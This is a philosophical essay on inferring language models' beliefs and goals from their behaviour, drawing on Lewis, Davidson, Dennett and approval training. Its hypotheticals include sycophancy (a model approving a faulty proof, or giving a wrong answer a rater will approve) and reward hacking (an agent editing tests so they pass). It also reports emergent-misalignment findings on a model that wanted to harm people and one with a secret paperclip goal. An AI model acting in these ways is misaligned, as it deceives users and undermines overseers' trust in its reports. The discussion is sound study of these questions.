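# Inferring the goals and beliefs of language models from their behaviour, and when this fails

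## Beliefs, desires and how language models are trained

People explain each other's behaviour by inferring what they want and believe. A neighbour who sees a woman leave home with an umbrella concludes that she thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly as it applies to people. Users and researchers now also apply it to large language models, which are programs that produce text and, increasingly, operate other software.

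In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, where the novelist Balzac got married. It replied that the wedding took place in Berdychiv, Ukraine. If a friend gave that answer, it would suggest that the friend believes it and wants to pass the information on. The informing reading explains the chatbot's answer in the same way: the model says something because it believes it and aims to inform. A rival hypothesis, the approval reading, is that the model says it because it expects approval. This is plausible because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. Both readings predict the Berdychiv answer and most ordinary replies.

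### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has when she takes something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, and that having one requires neither reflection nor doubt. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give nearly the same definition. Philosophers disagree about what a creature or machine must be like to have such an attitude.

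Desire is harder to define. The most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter simply because she tends to do it. Even with that condition, some cases are still a problem for the theory. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. So a system can regularly bring something about, and even foresee it, without aiming at it. A regular pattern in a chatbot's replies may likewise be a habit left over from training.

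Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to the appearance of goodness, to attention or to learning. According to Timothy Schroeder's learning theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which even a creature unable to move or feel might do. This theory fits language models less well than it seems to, because the scores that drive their learning come from the developer, and a model need not represent what the scores reward. The action-based theory is the one that suits inference from behaviour.

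An intention is a commitment to doing something. It typically arises when someone desires an outcome, believes that an act would produce it, and has no stronger conflicting desire. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time. This planning role matters much more when a system works through a task of many steps than when it gives a single reply.

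People often have several reasons for an act but act on only one of them, a point the American philosopher Donald Davidson made central to the theory of action. The woman may think it will rain and also owe the umbrella to a friend. Davidson concluded, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, that to give someone's reason is to give a cause of what she did. It is therefore not enough to find a reason that would make sense of the act, because that reason must also have caused it.

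### Degrees of belief and strengths of desire

Beliefs and desires come in degrees, and predictions of what an agent will do often depend on those degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

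The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Her utility is 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet.

- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

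She takes the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4, 8 and 2, she would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. With the same credence in rain, she would therefore leave it behind. The neighbour has to infer her credence and utilities from what she does, and a single choice is weak evidence for them. Even given the first set of utilities, her taking the umbrella shows only that her credence in rain is at least 0.5.

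An observer who ignores degrees of belief can even infer the opposite of what someone believes. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone finds a mushroom and has a credence of 0.8 that it is an edible paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. She assigns a utility of +1 to a good meal, −1 to staying hungry and −100 to death. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry, so she leaves it alone. An onlooker might well conclude that she thinks the mushroom is poisonous, when she thinks it is probably edible.

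### What it takes to have a belief

We usually take for granted that other people have beliefs, but whether a chatbot has any is an open question, and two families of theory answer it differently. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. According to representationalism, a believer must contain an internal state that represents the fact in question and plays the right causal role.

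In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981), the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's material make-up. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett notes that this assumption fails if the clock has been pumped full of liquid helium, and the predictor then has to go back to physics. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the thing is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. A person playing against a chess computer does this when she reasons that it won't take her knight, because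 it would then lose a rook.

For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. One objection is that this would make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no prediction we didn't already have. Another objection is that nothing would qualify, because a sufficiently clever physicist could predict people particle by particle without referring to their beliefs. Dennett answers that such a physicist would miss a real pattern. For example, a broker can order 500 shares by countless different movements of finger and voice, all with the same effect on the market. We are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but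 how well it works is an objective fact.

The more richly a system connects with the world, the more specific the beliefs we can ascribe to it. A thermostat could also control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it justifies ascribing beliefs about *heat*. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations would fit.

Davidson reached a similar position by starting from language. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker whose language she does not know at all, and who must work out what the speaker means, believes and wants from the speaker's behaviour and its surroundings. For Davidson, a believer is a being that such an interpreter could succeed in understanding. The American philosopher David Lewis later set out explicit principles for the interpreter to follow. One is that the beliefs and desires she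 ascribes to an agent should give it good reasons for what it does.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They consider a rival explanation, that a model is like a library or a printing press, which passes on what human authors meant and has no beliefs of its own. They think this view explains sentences nobody has written before surprisingly well, since a model can take both its words and its sentence structure from human text. The view has more difficulty explaining how a model can make up a name for a newly invented thing and go on to use it, because no human author ever used the name for that thing. Beliefs and intentions would explain this more simply. Lederman and Mahowald present the argument as persuasive only to the extent that one accepts interpretationism.

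Representationalists hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on its internal states. Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner "language of thought". To believe that water is H2O is to have a sentence with that content stored and available for reasoning and planning. Fred Dretske started from simpler cases, such as marine bacteria containing tiny magnets that steer them down towards water low in oxygen. The magnets therefore have the function of indicating a direction. Dretske attributed beliefs only to creatures with an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. On his account, a state's content depends partly on its history, so a language model's training record would be part of the evidence about what its internal states represent.

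The two theories therefore treat the umbrella inference differently. Interpretationists hold that an ascription is true because it succeeds in predicting what the system would do, including in situations that have not yet come up. Representationalists treat behaviour as evidence of internal states, so an ascription can predict well and still be false, and examining the system's internals could show that it is. The disagreement is sharpest when two ascriptions predict equally well in every situation. Dennett and Davidson both accept that there may then be no fact about which is correct, whereas a representationalist can keep looking for one. But if the informing reading and the approval reading lead to different predictions in even one situation, both camps count them as different hypotheses, and it makes sense to check what the system does in that situation.

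Chatbots pose a special difficulty for Dennett's method, which ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food and the absence of pain. Frankish points out that a language model has no such needs, so it has nothing to gain by informing or warning anyone. He concludes that it has millions of beliefs but only one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player answers each input as a cooperative human speaker would. He draws an analogy with a chess computer, which also has no needs and to which he ascribes only a desire to play chess.

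In both cases the desire comes from what the makers built the system to do, which leaves a gap in the argument. Frankish mentions in a footnote that feedback from human testers shapes newer models, and assumes it makes them better at the chat game. But the feedback could just as easily produce a player that aims to please testers, depending on the details of the training.

### How developers make a language model

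In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Developers gather an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training slightly adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, from horoscopes to encyclopedia articles. It needs a great deal of information about the world to do this well, but training favours truth only as far as the writers did, so where a typical author would write something false, the model is trained to predict the false sentence.

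A model that has only been through this stage makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers usually correct this by training the model on example conversations, and then move on to approval training, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that raters judge to be better. The main form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who are people or models standing in for people, compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. Collecting these comparisons is slow and expensive, so developers use a batch of them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which replies raters would prefer. The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

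This process favours accuracy mainly through the raters, who can mark a reply down when they spot an error. If they miss it, a confident mistake can score as well as a correct answer. Lederman and Mahowald report a proposal by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that human trainers also use this stage to pass on a standard aimed at truth, and so connect the model's words to the world. How far that holds for a given model must depend on what its raters could check.

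Developers also train models on tasks that software can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Before answering, current models usually write a reasoning trace in which they work through the problem, and training makes the kinds of trace that lead to high scores more common. The score doesn't depend on a rater's approval, but it measures only what the software checks, so a program can pass its tests and still fail to do what its user needed. In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages, so a finished model has been selected for producing likely text, gaining approval and scoring well on automatic checks.

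Many models now also work as agents. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text before writing its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Frankish ascribes richer desires to people than to chatbots because people's talk is embedded in a mass of other behaviour. Agents weaken this premise because they also do things other than talk, such as editing files and sending messages.

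### Why the goal matters

Suppose two models both have a credence of 0.9 that Balzac married in Berdychiv and 0.1 that he married in Paris. One assigns a utility of 1 to the user hearing the true answer, the other assigns a utility of 1 to the rater's approval, and both assign 0 to anything else. As long as raters look the answer up, both models say Berdychiv. Now suppose the rater is convinced that it was Paris and won't check, and both models put the chance that she approves of "Paris" at 0.8 and of "Berdychiv" at 0.2. For the model that aims to inform, "Berdychiv" still has an expected utility of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, so it says Berdychiv. For the model that aims at approval, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8, so it says Paris. The two models have the same beliefs, and nobody could have distinguished them by their answers to careful raters.

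With agents, the difference can do more damage than a wrong fact about a novelist. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. If repairing the program is the easiest way to pass, an agent that aims to make the program work and an agent that aims to make the tests pass will both repair it. If the fault is very hard to find and the agent can edit the tests, only the second has a reason to edit them. The company has to decide whether to leave the agent unsupervised before seeing what it does in that situation.

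## The rationalisation principle, step by step

### Lewis's problem

The neighbour who watches the woman with the umbrella speaks her language and can guess a good deal about her from the start. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter without these advantages. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of each particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. She knows nothing about his mind and can't understand a word he says. She has to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean.

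A full solution would state in our language what Karl believes and desires, and how strong each belief and desire is. It would also state these attitudes in his language and give the conditions under which each of his sentences is true. For example, if Karl speaks Pig Latin, the interpreter should discover that he believes snow is white, that he would express this by saying "ownsnay isyay itewhay", and that this sentence is true if snow is white.

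Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle what Karl believes and wants, whether or not anyone ever finds out. He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question, not to propose a research procedure. His answer starts from our common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. These platitudes define belief and desire, so Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever assignment more or less conforms to them. Lewis added the empirical claim that almost every human being has such an assignment, which he thought too well supported to need arguing. This claim covers only human beings, so an interpreter has to find out whether a given language model has such an assignment.

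For Lewis, an assignment that fits all the facts is correct by definition. An interpreter applying the principles in practice has only some of the facts, so an assignment can fit everything she has seen and still be wrong. The behaviour is also noisy, since a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) handles both difficulties by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output may reflect imperfectly. The method estimates this quantity from a model's replies to several prompts, then tests whether the estimate predicts what the model does in new circumstances. The estimates passed this test for highly capable models facing a limited set of decision problems.

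Interpreting a language model also has an advantage over interpreting a person. As Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, researchers can know nearly everything about the computation a model performs and can find out what it would do under various conditions. Lewis's problem is therefore closer to a real-life task for AI systems than it was for Karl. Chalmers also notes that Davidson's interpreter has to rely on behaviour alone, whereas Lewis's may also examine the system's internal workings.

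### The principle and its mathematical form

According to the rationalisation principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should ascribe beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do. Lewis states this more exactly with decision theory. Take a list of the ways Karl might behave at a given moment, drawn up so that exactly one of them will happen. The one that does happen must have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, under the credences and utilities we ascribe to him. In symbols, if Karl does *a*, then for every alternative *b*:

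Σ C(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) ≥ Σ C(*o* | *b*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, C(*o* | *a*) is Karl's credence in *o* given that he does *a*, and U(*o*) is his utility for *o*. The umbrella calculation used the same theory to get from a woman's credences and utilities to her choice. The interpreter instead starts with the choice and looks for credences and utilities that satisfy the inequality. Each further choice she observes may rule out some candidates.

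Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean raw behaviour, such as the movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path. Signing a cheque is not raw behaviour, because describing the movement that way already assumes something about Karl's intentions. The raw behaviour of a language model is a string of tokens, so someone who reports that the model told a user her proof was correct has already begun to interpret it. This interpretation is easy to overlook when the model writes in English.

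The principle also doesn't require Karl to be perfectly rational. His attitudes need only be coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities of his options. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis's theory, collects later papers and letters in which Lewis says that people only approximate to decision theory, partly because nobody could store and process such detailed probabilities and utilities. The correct interpretation is therefore not always the one that makes the agent look most rational. Otherwise, an interpreter could rationalise any blunder by inventing a desire that it serves. A model that drops a digit in a long multiplication is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have wanted to give the wrong product.

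### The other five principles

Lewis lists five further principles, two of which matter most for language models. Under the charity principle, we ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have. In a crude version, these are our own, as far as the other principles allow. Lewis preferred a version that makes allowances for Karl's life. In this version, we don't ascribe beliefs he has been given no reason to share, and we do ascribe the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. More precisely, the same method of learning should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his evidence. The same basic values should likewise lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his beliefs.

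Lewis says "roughly" because training can alter both the learning method and the values. Karl, for example, may have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. If common sense told us exactly what such training does, Lewis would build those effects into the principle. Otherwise he would leave them out and apply the principle loosely.

These allowances are large for a language model. Much of its evidence is its training text, so we should expect it to share some common errors. Approval training may also have given it basic values unlike any person's. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes a test close to charity for whether something inside a language model counts as a belief: it should be true in the cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. This qualification serves the same purpose as Lewis's allowance for evidence.

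Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that nobody can apply charity from scratch. The interpreter would first have to know what evidence Karl had received and how plausible he found various hypotheses before receiving it. Elliott replies that Lewis never meant the interpreter to settle these matters first, because she works out Karl's experiences, beliefs and desires together, each constraining the others. The difficulty is smaller for a language model because the interpreter can read the evidence it receives within a conversation, though no record lists how plausible the model found various hypotheses beforehand.

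The other principle that matters most here is manifestation, which says that we can normally infer Karl's beliefs, as he would put them, from what he is disposed to say. Lewis makes an exception where Karl has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Approval training might give a model a standing reason of this kind, since developers don't optimise chatbots to communicate information, as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) emphasises. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for inferring desires from speech, but he didn't see how to state it.

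The remaining principles connect Karl's attitudes with his language:

- **Truthfulness.** Karl's attitudes should be those of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, believe that his companions want the same, and believe that there is a lion when he hears the word.
- **Generativity.** The meanings of Karl's sentences should follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones.
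- **Triangle.** If a sentence of Karl's and a sentence of ours mean the same, he should believe what they express to the same degree whichever sentence we use to report it.

### Starting from speech or from attitudes

An interpreter can apply these principles in different orders, and the order affects how much trust she places in what Karl says. Davidson's interpreter starts from speech. Lewis reconstructs a procedure of this kind as follows:

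1. Use charity to make a first guess at Karl's beliefs and desires.
2. Set aside the occasions on which, according to that guess, he has a reason to deceive. Treat the rest of what he is disposed to say as an expression of belief.
3. Find meanings for his sentences that make those beliefs come out as reasonable as possible while keeping the rules of his language simple.
4. Adjust his desires so that they rationalise everything he does.
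5. Check whether the new beliefs and desires change which occasions belong in step 2. If they do, go round again.

Lewis doubts that this method is adequate, because it treats language mainly as a vehicle for expressing belief and neglects both the social practice of speaking and the effects of belief on everything else Karl does. Lewis's own order is nearly the reverse. The interpreter first ascribes all of Karl's beliefs and desires, using only rationalisation and charity. At this stage she treats the sounds he makes like any other behaviour to be rationalised. She then works out what his sentences mean from his attitudes towards speaking and hearing them, with the help of truthfulness and generativity. Finally, she uses the triangle principle to restate his beliefs and desires in his own language. Manifestation should then hold automatically, and Lewis calls it redundant.

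Suppose a model writes "The proof is correct." An interpreter who starts from speech takes this as a sign that the model believes the proof is correct, unless she has found a reason for the model to deceive. One who follows Lewis instead asks which beliefs and desires would make writing those words an agent's best option. The answer may include the belief that the proof is correct, but it doesn't have to.

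People often interpret each other in the second way. For example, someone may praise a friend's awful cake out of kindness, and the friend may allow for that. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* describes research that analyses models' replies as a compromise between being informative and being kind. By default, the models often prioritised being informative, but prompts could easily shift them towards highly sycophantic patterns.

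Lewis's order suits Karl better than it suits a chatbot. Karl eats, walks and runs away from things, so the interpreter has plenty to rationalise before she considers his speech, whereas a chatbot only produces text. The second step also relies on the speaker wanting to say "Ionlay!" only when there is a lion, but a model that wants nothing but approval has that desire only as a means to approval, if at all. In practice, interpreters avoid this problem by assuming that a model's words mean what they mean when used by the people who wrote its training text.

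### What the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem adds

We can infer very little about an agent's beliefs and goals from a single choice, but we might infer much more from a complete pattern of preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain why a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory struck both Lewis and Davidson. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences between propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news she might receive. The value of a piece of news is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each way is, given that news. Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are credences and utilities under which she prefers one piece of news to another exactly when the first has the higher value. One of these axioms is that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.

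Bolker's theorem seems to help the interpreter. An older method, due to Frank Ramsey, derives credences and utilities from an agent's attitudes to bets, but nobody can offer Karl a bet without first learning his language. With the theorem, the interpreter needs only his preferences, which she might hope to infer from his choices.

The theorem doesn't show that there is only one suitable set of credences and utilities. If we fix the value of news that was certain anyway at zero, Karl's preferences determine the product of credence and utility for each proposition, and in general they don't separate the two factors. Suppose a mathematician is waiting to hear from a journal. Here are two interpretations of her:

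| Decision | First interpretation: credence, utility | Second interpretation: credence, utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.2, 2 | 0.4, 1 |
| Sent back for revision | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Rejected | 0.4, −1 | 0.2, −2 |

On the first interpretation she is pessimistic and doesn't mind rejection much. On the second she is hopeful and dreads it. The products are 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in both cases, and both interpretations yield the same preferences among all the news she could get. For instance, learning only that the journal hasn't rejected her paper is worth 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, on the first interpretation and 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, on the second. On both, this news is better than hearing that she must revise and worse than hearing of an acceptance. So we can't even tell from her preferences whether she thinks acceptance or rejection more likely.

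Stronger theorems do fix an agent's credences, but they assume more about her preferences. Leonard Savage's theorem requires her to have preferences about acts that would have the same consequence whatever happened. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that one such act would have to have the same consequence whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. They conclude that the prospects for basing interpretation on such theorems are bleak.

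Elliott accepts that preferences alone often fail to determine credences, but denies that Lewis needed them to. Lewis also relied on evidence and on limits to what an agent can reasonably believe and want. In the journal example, suppose the mathematician knows that the journal accepts a fifth of the papers it receives and rejects two fifths, and has no special information about her own paper. She then ought to have the credences in the first interpretation. Charity lets us assume that she does, and we can then work out her utilities from her preferences.

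### Lewis's later corrections

Lewis came to think that his 1974 paper tied the interpretation of Karl too closely to Karl's own behaviour. In postscripts to the reprint in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) says that we should first interpret Karl's kind. He compares Karl with a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state normally causes. The state may have different effects in a defective calculator, but we still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool, even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people.

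The best scheme of interpretation is thus the one that works best across many individuals, times and possible circumstances. This is a reason not to interpret a language model from one strange conversation alone. It is less clear which kind a model belongs to, since we could group it with copies of the same network or with every model that a company trained in the same way.

The postscripts also add first-person beliefs. Karl can believe "I am a fool" without believing that Karl is a fool, if he doesn't realise that he is Karl. Similarly, a model might believe that its developer is testing one of their models today without believing "I am being tested", and only the second belief gives it a reason to behave differently.

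Elliott reconstructs a further correction from Lewis's later work. The ascribed credences and utilities should rationalise both what Karl does now and what he would do after receiving any other evidence, once we update the credences on it. Elliott gives the example of a man who is afraid of clowns. Part of having that fear is that he would run away from a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown. We can rarely find out what a person would have done with different evidence, but we can start several copies of a language model from the same state and give each a different message.

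### A model that approves a proof

Suppose a user asks a model to review a proof, and it replies that the proof is correct. Assume its only alternative was to say that the proof is incorrect. On the informing reading, the model has a credence of 0.9 that the proof is correct, and it assigns a utility of 1 to making a true statement and 0 to making a false one. On the approval reading, its credence that the proof is correct is 0.1, and it assigns a utility of 1 to approval and 0 to disapproval. It puts the chance of approval at 0.8 if it says "correct" and 0.3 if it says "incorrect". The table gives the expected utilities for these two readings, then for the same two desires with the credences about the proof swapped.

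| What the model wants | Credence that the proof is correct | Saying "correct" | Saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a true statement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Approval | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To make a true statement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Approval | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both readings rationalise the reply, as does the combination in the last row. The principle excludes only a model that wants to make a true statement and thinks the proof is wrong. The wider margin of the informing reading, 0.9 against 0.1, doesn't count in its favour, because the principle requires only that the chosen act be at least as good as the alternative. If we knew that the model wanted to make true statements, we could infer from its reply that its credence was at least 0.5, but if we knew that it wanted approval, we could infer nothing about its credence, because credence doesn't enter into that calculation.

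Charity can help us estimate the model's credence that the proof is correct. If the proof contains an obvious gap, of a kind the model reliably finds when shown the step in isolation, then the model ought to believe that the proof is wrong. Of the two desires, only the desire for approval still explains what it said. If the gap is so subtle that we would have missed it ourselves with the same evidence and training, we should ascribe an honest mistake. If the proof is sound and easy to check, the model ought to have a high credence that it is correct. That counts against the approval reading as stated, but not against the case in the last row, where the model believes the proof is correct and says so only to get approval.

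Charity is less useful for identifying the desire itself. A good reviewer wants to give a true verdict, so we might ascribe that desire to the model, but under the principle we must also allow for its approval training. Lewis would allow only common-sense knowledge of the effects of training, which doesn't cover reward models. A practical interpreter can ignore that restriction, but she then needs evidence about how approval training affects a model's goals.

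We can't tell whether Manifestation applies until we know what the model wants. The principle is to take the model's statement as a sign of what it believes, unless the model has a reason to deceive. This seems to favour the informing reading, but on the approval reading the model does have such a reason, because it expects "correct" to win approval more often than the verdict it thinks is true.

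Repeating the steps of the speech-first method doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the proof is hard enough that we can't say what the model ought to believe about it. If the interpreter first guesses that the model wants to inform, she finds no reason for deception, accepts its statement as a sign of belief and ascribes a credence of 0.9. The reply then makes sense, so she has no reason to revise her guess. If she first guesses that it wants approval and believes the proof is wrong, she disregards the statement as possibly deceptive, and the reply again makes sense without any revision. Lewis hoped the procedure would settle on a stable answer after a few rounds, provided the result didn't depend too much on the first guess, but here it depends entirely on that guess.

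## Which system is interpreted, and whether it acts for reasons

Lewis's interpreter knows which body is Karl's, so she knows which movements to explain. An interpreter of a language model has to choose which system to interpret. A company trains one network and runs copies of it on many computers. Many people hold separate conversations with it, and in each conversation it writes the lines of a character with a name and a manner. "The model told her that the proof was correct" could be about the network, one of its copies, a single conversation or the character, and each has a different record of behaviour.

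### The network, the conversation and the character

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her proof is correct, and it says yes. In another conversation, a second user presents the same proof as a rival's work, and the chatbot replies that the proof has a gap. Whether the two replies are inconsistent depends on which system we interpret.

| System | Its behaviour | What counts as inconsistency |
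|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Whatever it would write after any text, including fiction | Contradictory assertions in any two conversations |
| One conversation | The replies in that conversation, and those it would have given to other messages | Contradictory assertions or unexplained changes of goal within the conversation |
| The character | The lines the network writes for it, wherever it appears | Conduct that doesn't fit the rest of its personality |

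If we interpret the network, a single agent has affirmed in one conversation and denied in another that the proof is correct, so at most one reply can express what it believes. If we interpret each conversation as a separate agent, two agents disagree. If we interpret the character, our interpretation depends on what that character is like. A tactful reviewer might soften a verdict for the author, but a frank one wouldn't reverse it.

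Frankish briefly addresses this choice in a footnote to his discussion of chatbots' beliefs. He rejects the abstract model, such as GPT-4 considered as a type, because abstract things have no causal power of their own. He settles on a physical copy running on a server, but thinks there may be a case for an agent that exists only during a chat session.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a thread, his term for a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the alternatives Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual instance of the model spread over several machines. Hardware is a poor candidate because a company can send successive messages in one conversation to different machines, and one machine can serve many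 users at once. A machine's record would therefore mix fragments of different people's conversations. The text so far connects the replies in a single conversation, since the surrounding program feeds it back to the network with every new message.

Chalmers describes these entities as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. The term leaves open whether the system really believes it. Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to say whether it does. The answer matters to a representationalist, but an interpreter who only wants to predict the next reply doesn't need it.

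The third candidate, the character, owes much to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who with colleagues described chatbots in 2023 as playing roles. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, calls such characters "simulacra". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, develop the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. According to them, a network learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They gave a model trained only to predict text a story to continue, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. The network has to keep track of what David wants in order to write this, but nobody would conclude that the network wants the job. Marks and colleagues think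 it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant for the same reason as to David, but much riskier to ascribe them to the network.

Their evidence includes a surprising result from training a model to put security flaws into code that users had asked for. The model also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if training teaches the network what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who slips flaws into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. The effect disappears when the users explicitly ask for insecure code, as this explanation predicts, since writing it is then no sign of malice.

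A character's statements about its goals can still mislead. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". This goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, which are part of the text the network learned to predict. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the later training, which shapes the Assistant, encouraged a goal of making paperclips. The network probably supplied a stock motive for a character written as having a secret goal.

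The network may also have goals of its own, separate from the character's. On one view that Marks and colleagues describe, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network has aims and plays the Assistant to further them. Both readings of the chatbot's verdict on the proof could then be true, one of the character and the other of the network. The Assistant might be a reviewer who wants to inform, while the network writes such a reviewer because it expects approval for doing so.

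### Instability and the session reply

Having a goal partly means being ready to pursue it by different means. Someone who wants to get to the station will take a bus if the footpath is closed. Language models often respond very differently to slightly different wordings of the same request, which makes it hard to see their outputs as means to any one end. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. It affects beliefs too. In one of Frankish's trials, the chatbot gave Paris as the place of Balzac's wedding, though it usually gave Berdychiv.

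Some of the variation is due to chance, because the surrounding program usually draws each token at random, using the network's probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, stress that at any higher temperature a model may give contradictory answers to the same question. They contrast this with a New Yorker, Sita, who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She might word her directions in many ways, but every version would describe the route she has in mind.

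How damaging this is depends on how much the content varies, which an interpreter can check by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model gives the same route in 98 of 100 attempts, chance mostly affects its wording, as it might with Sita. If it gives two incompatible routes 50 times each, there is little reason to say that it believes either.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the instability objection. The first is that the model has a stable desire to please the user, which all its varied outputs serve. In the second, they accept that behaviour varies between conversations and treat each session as a separate agent. If someone asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Playing chess well is hard, so the desire to win helps explain the agent's moves, even if that desire lasts only as long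 as the game.

The session reply works better for goals than for beliefs. Asking for a game of chess gives the second agent a goal that the first one lacked, but rewording a question about Balzac provides no new evidence about where he married. Two sessions that differ only in wording share the same training, so under the charity principle we should expect them to have the same belief. If one answers Berdychiv and the other answers Paris, calling them two agents doesn't explain the difference.

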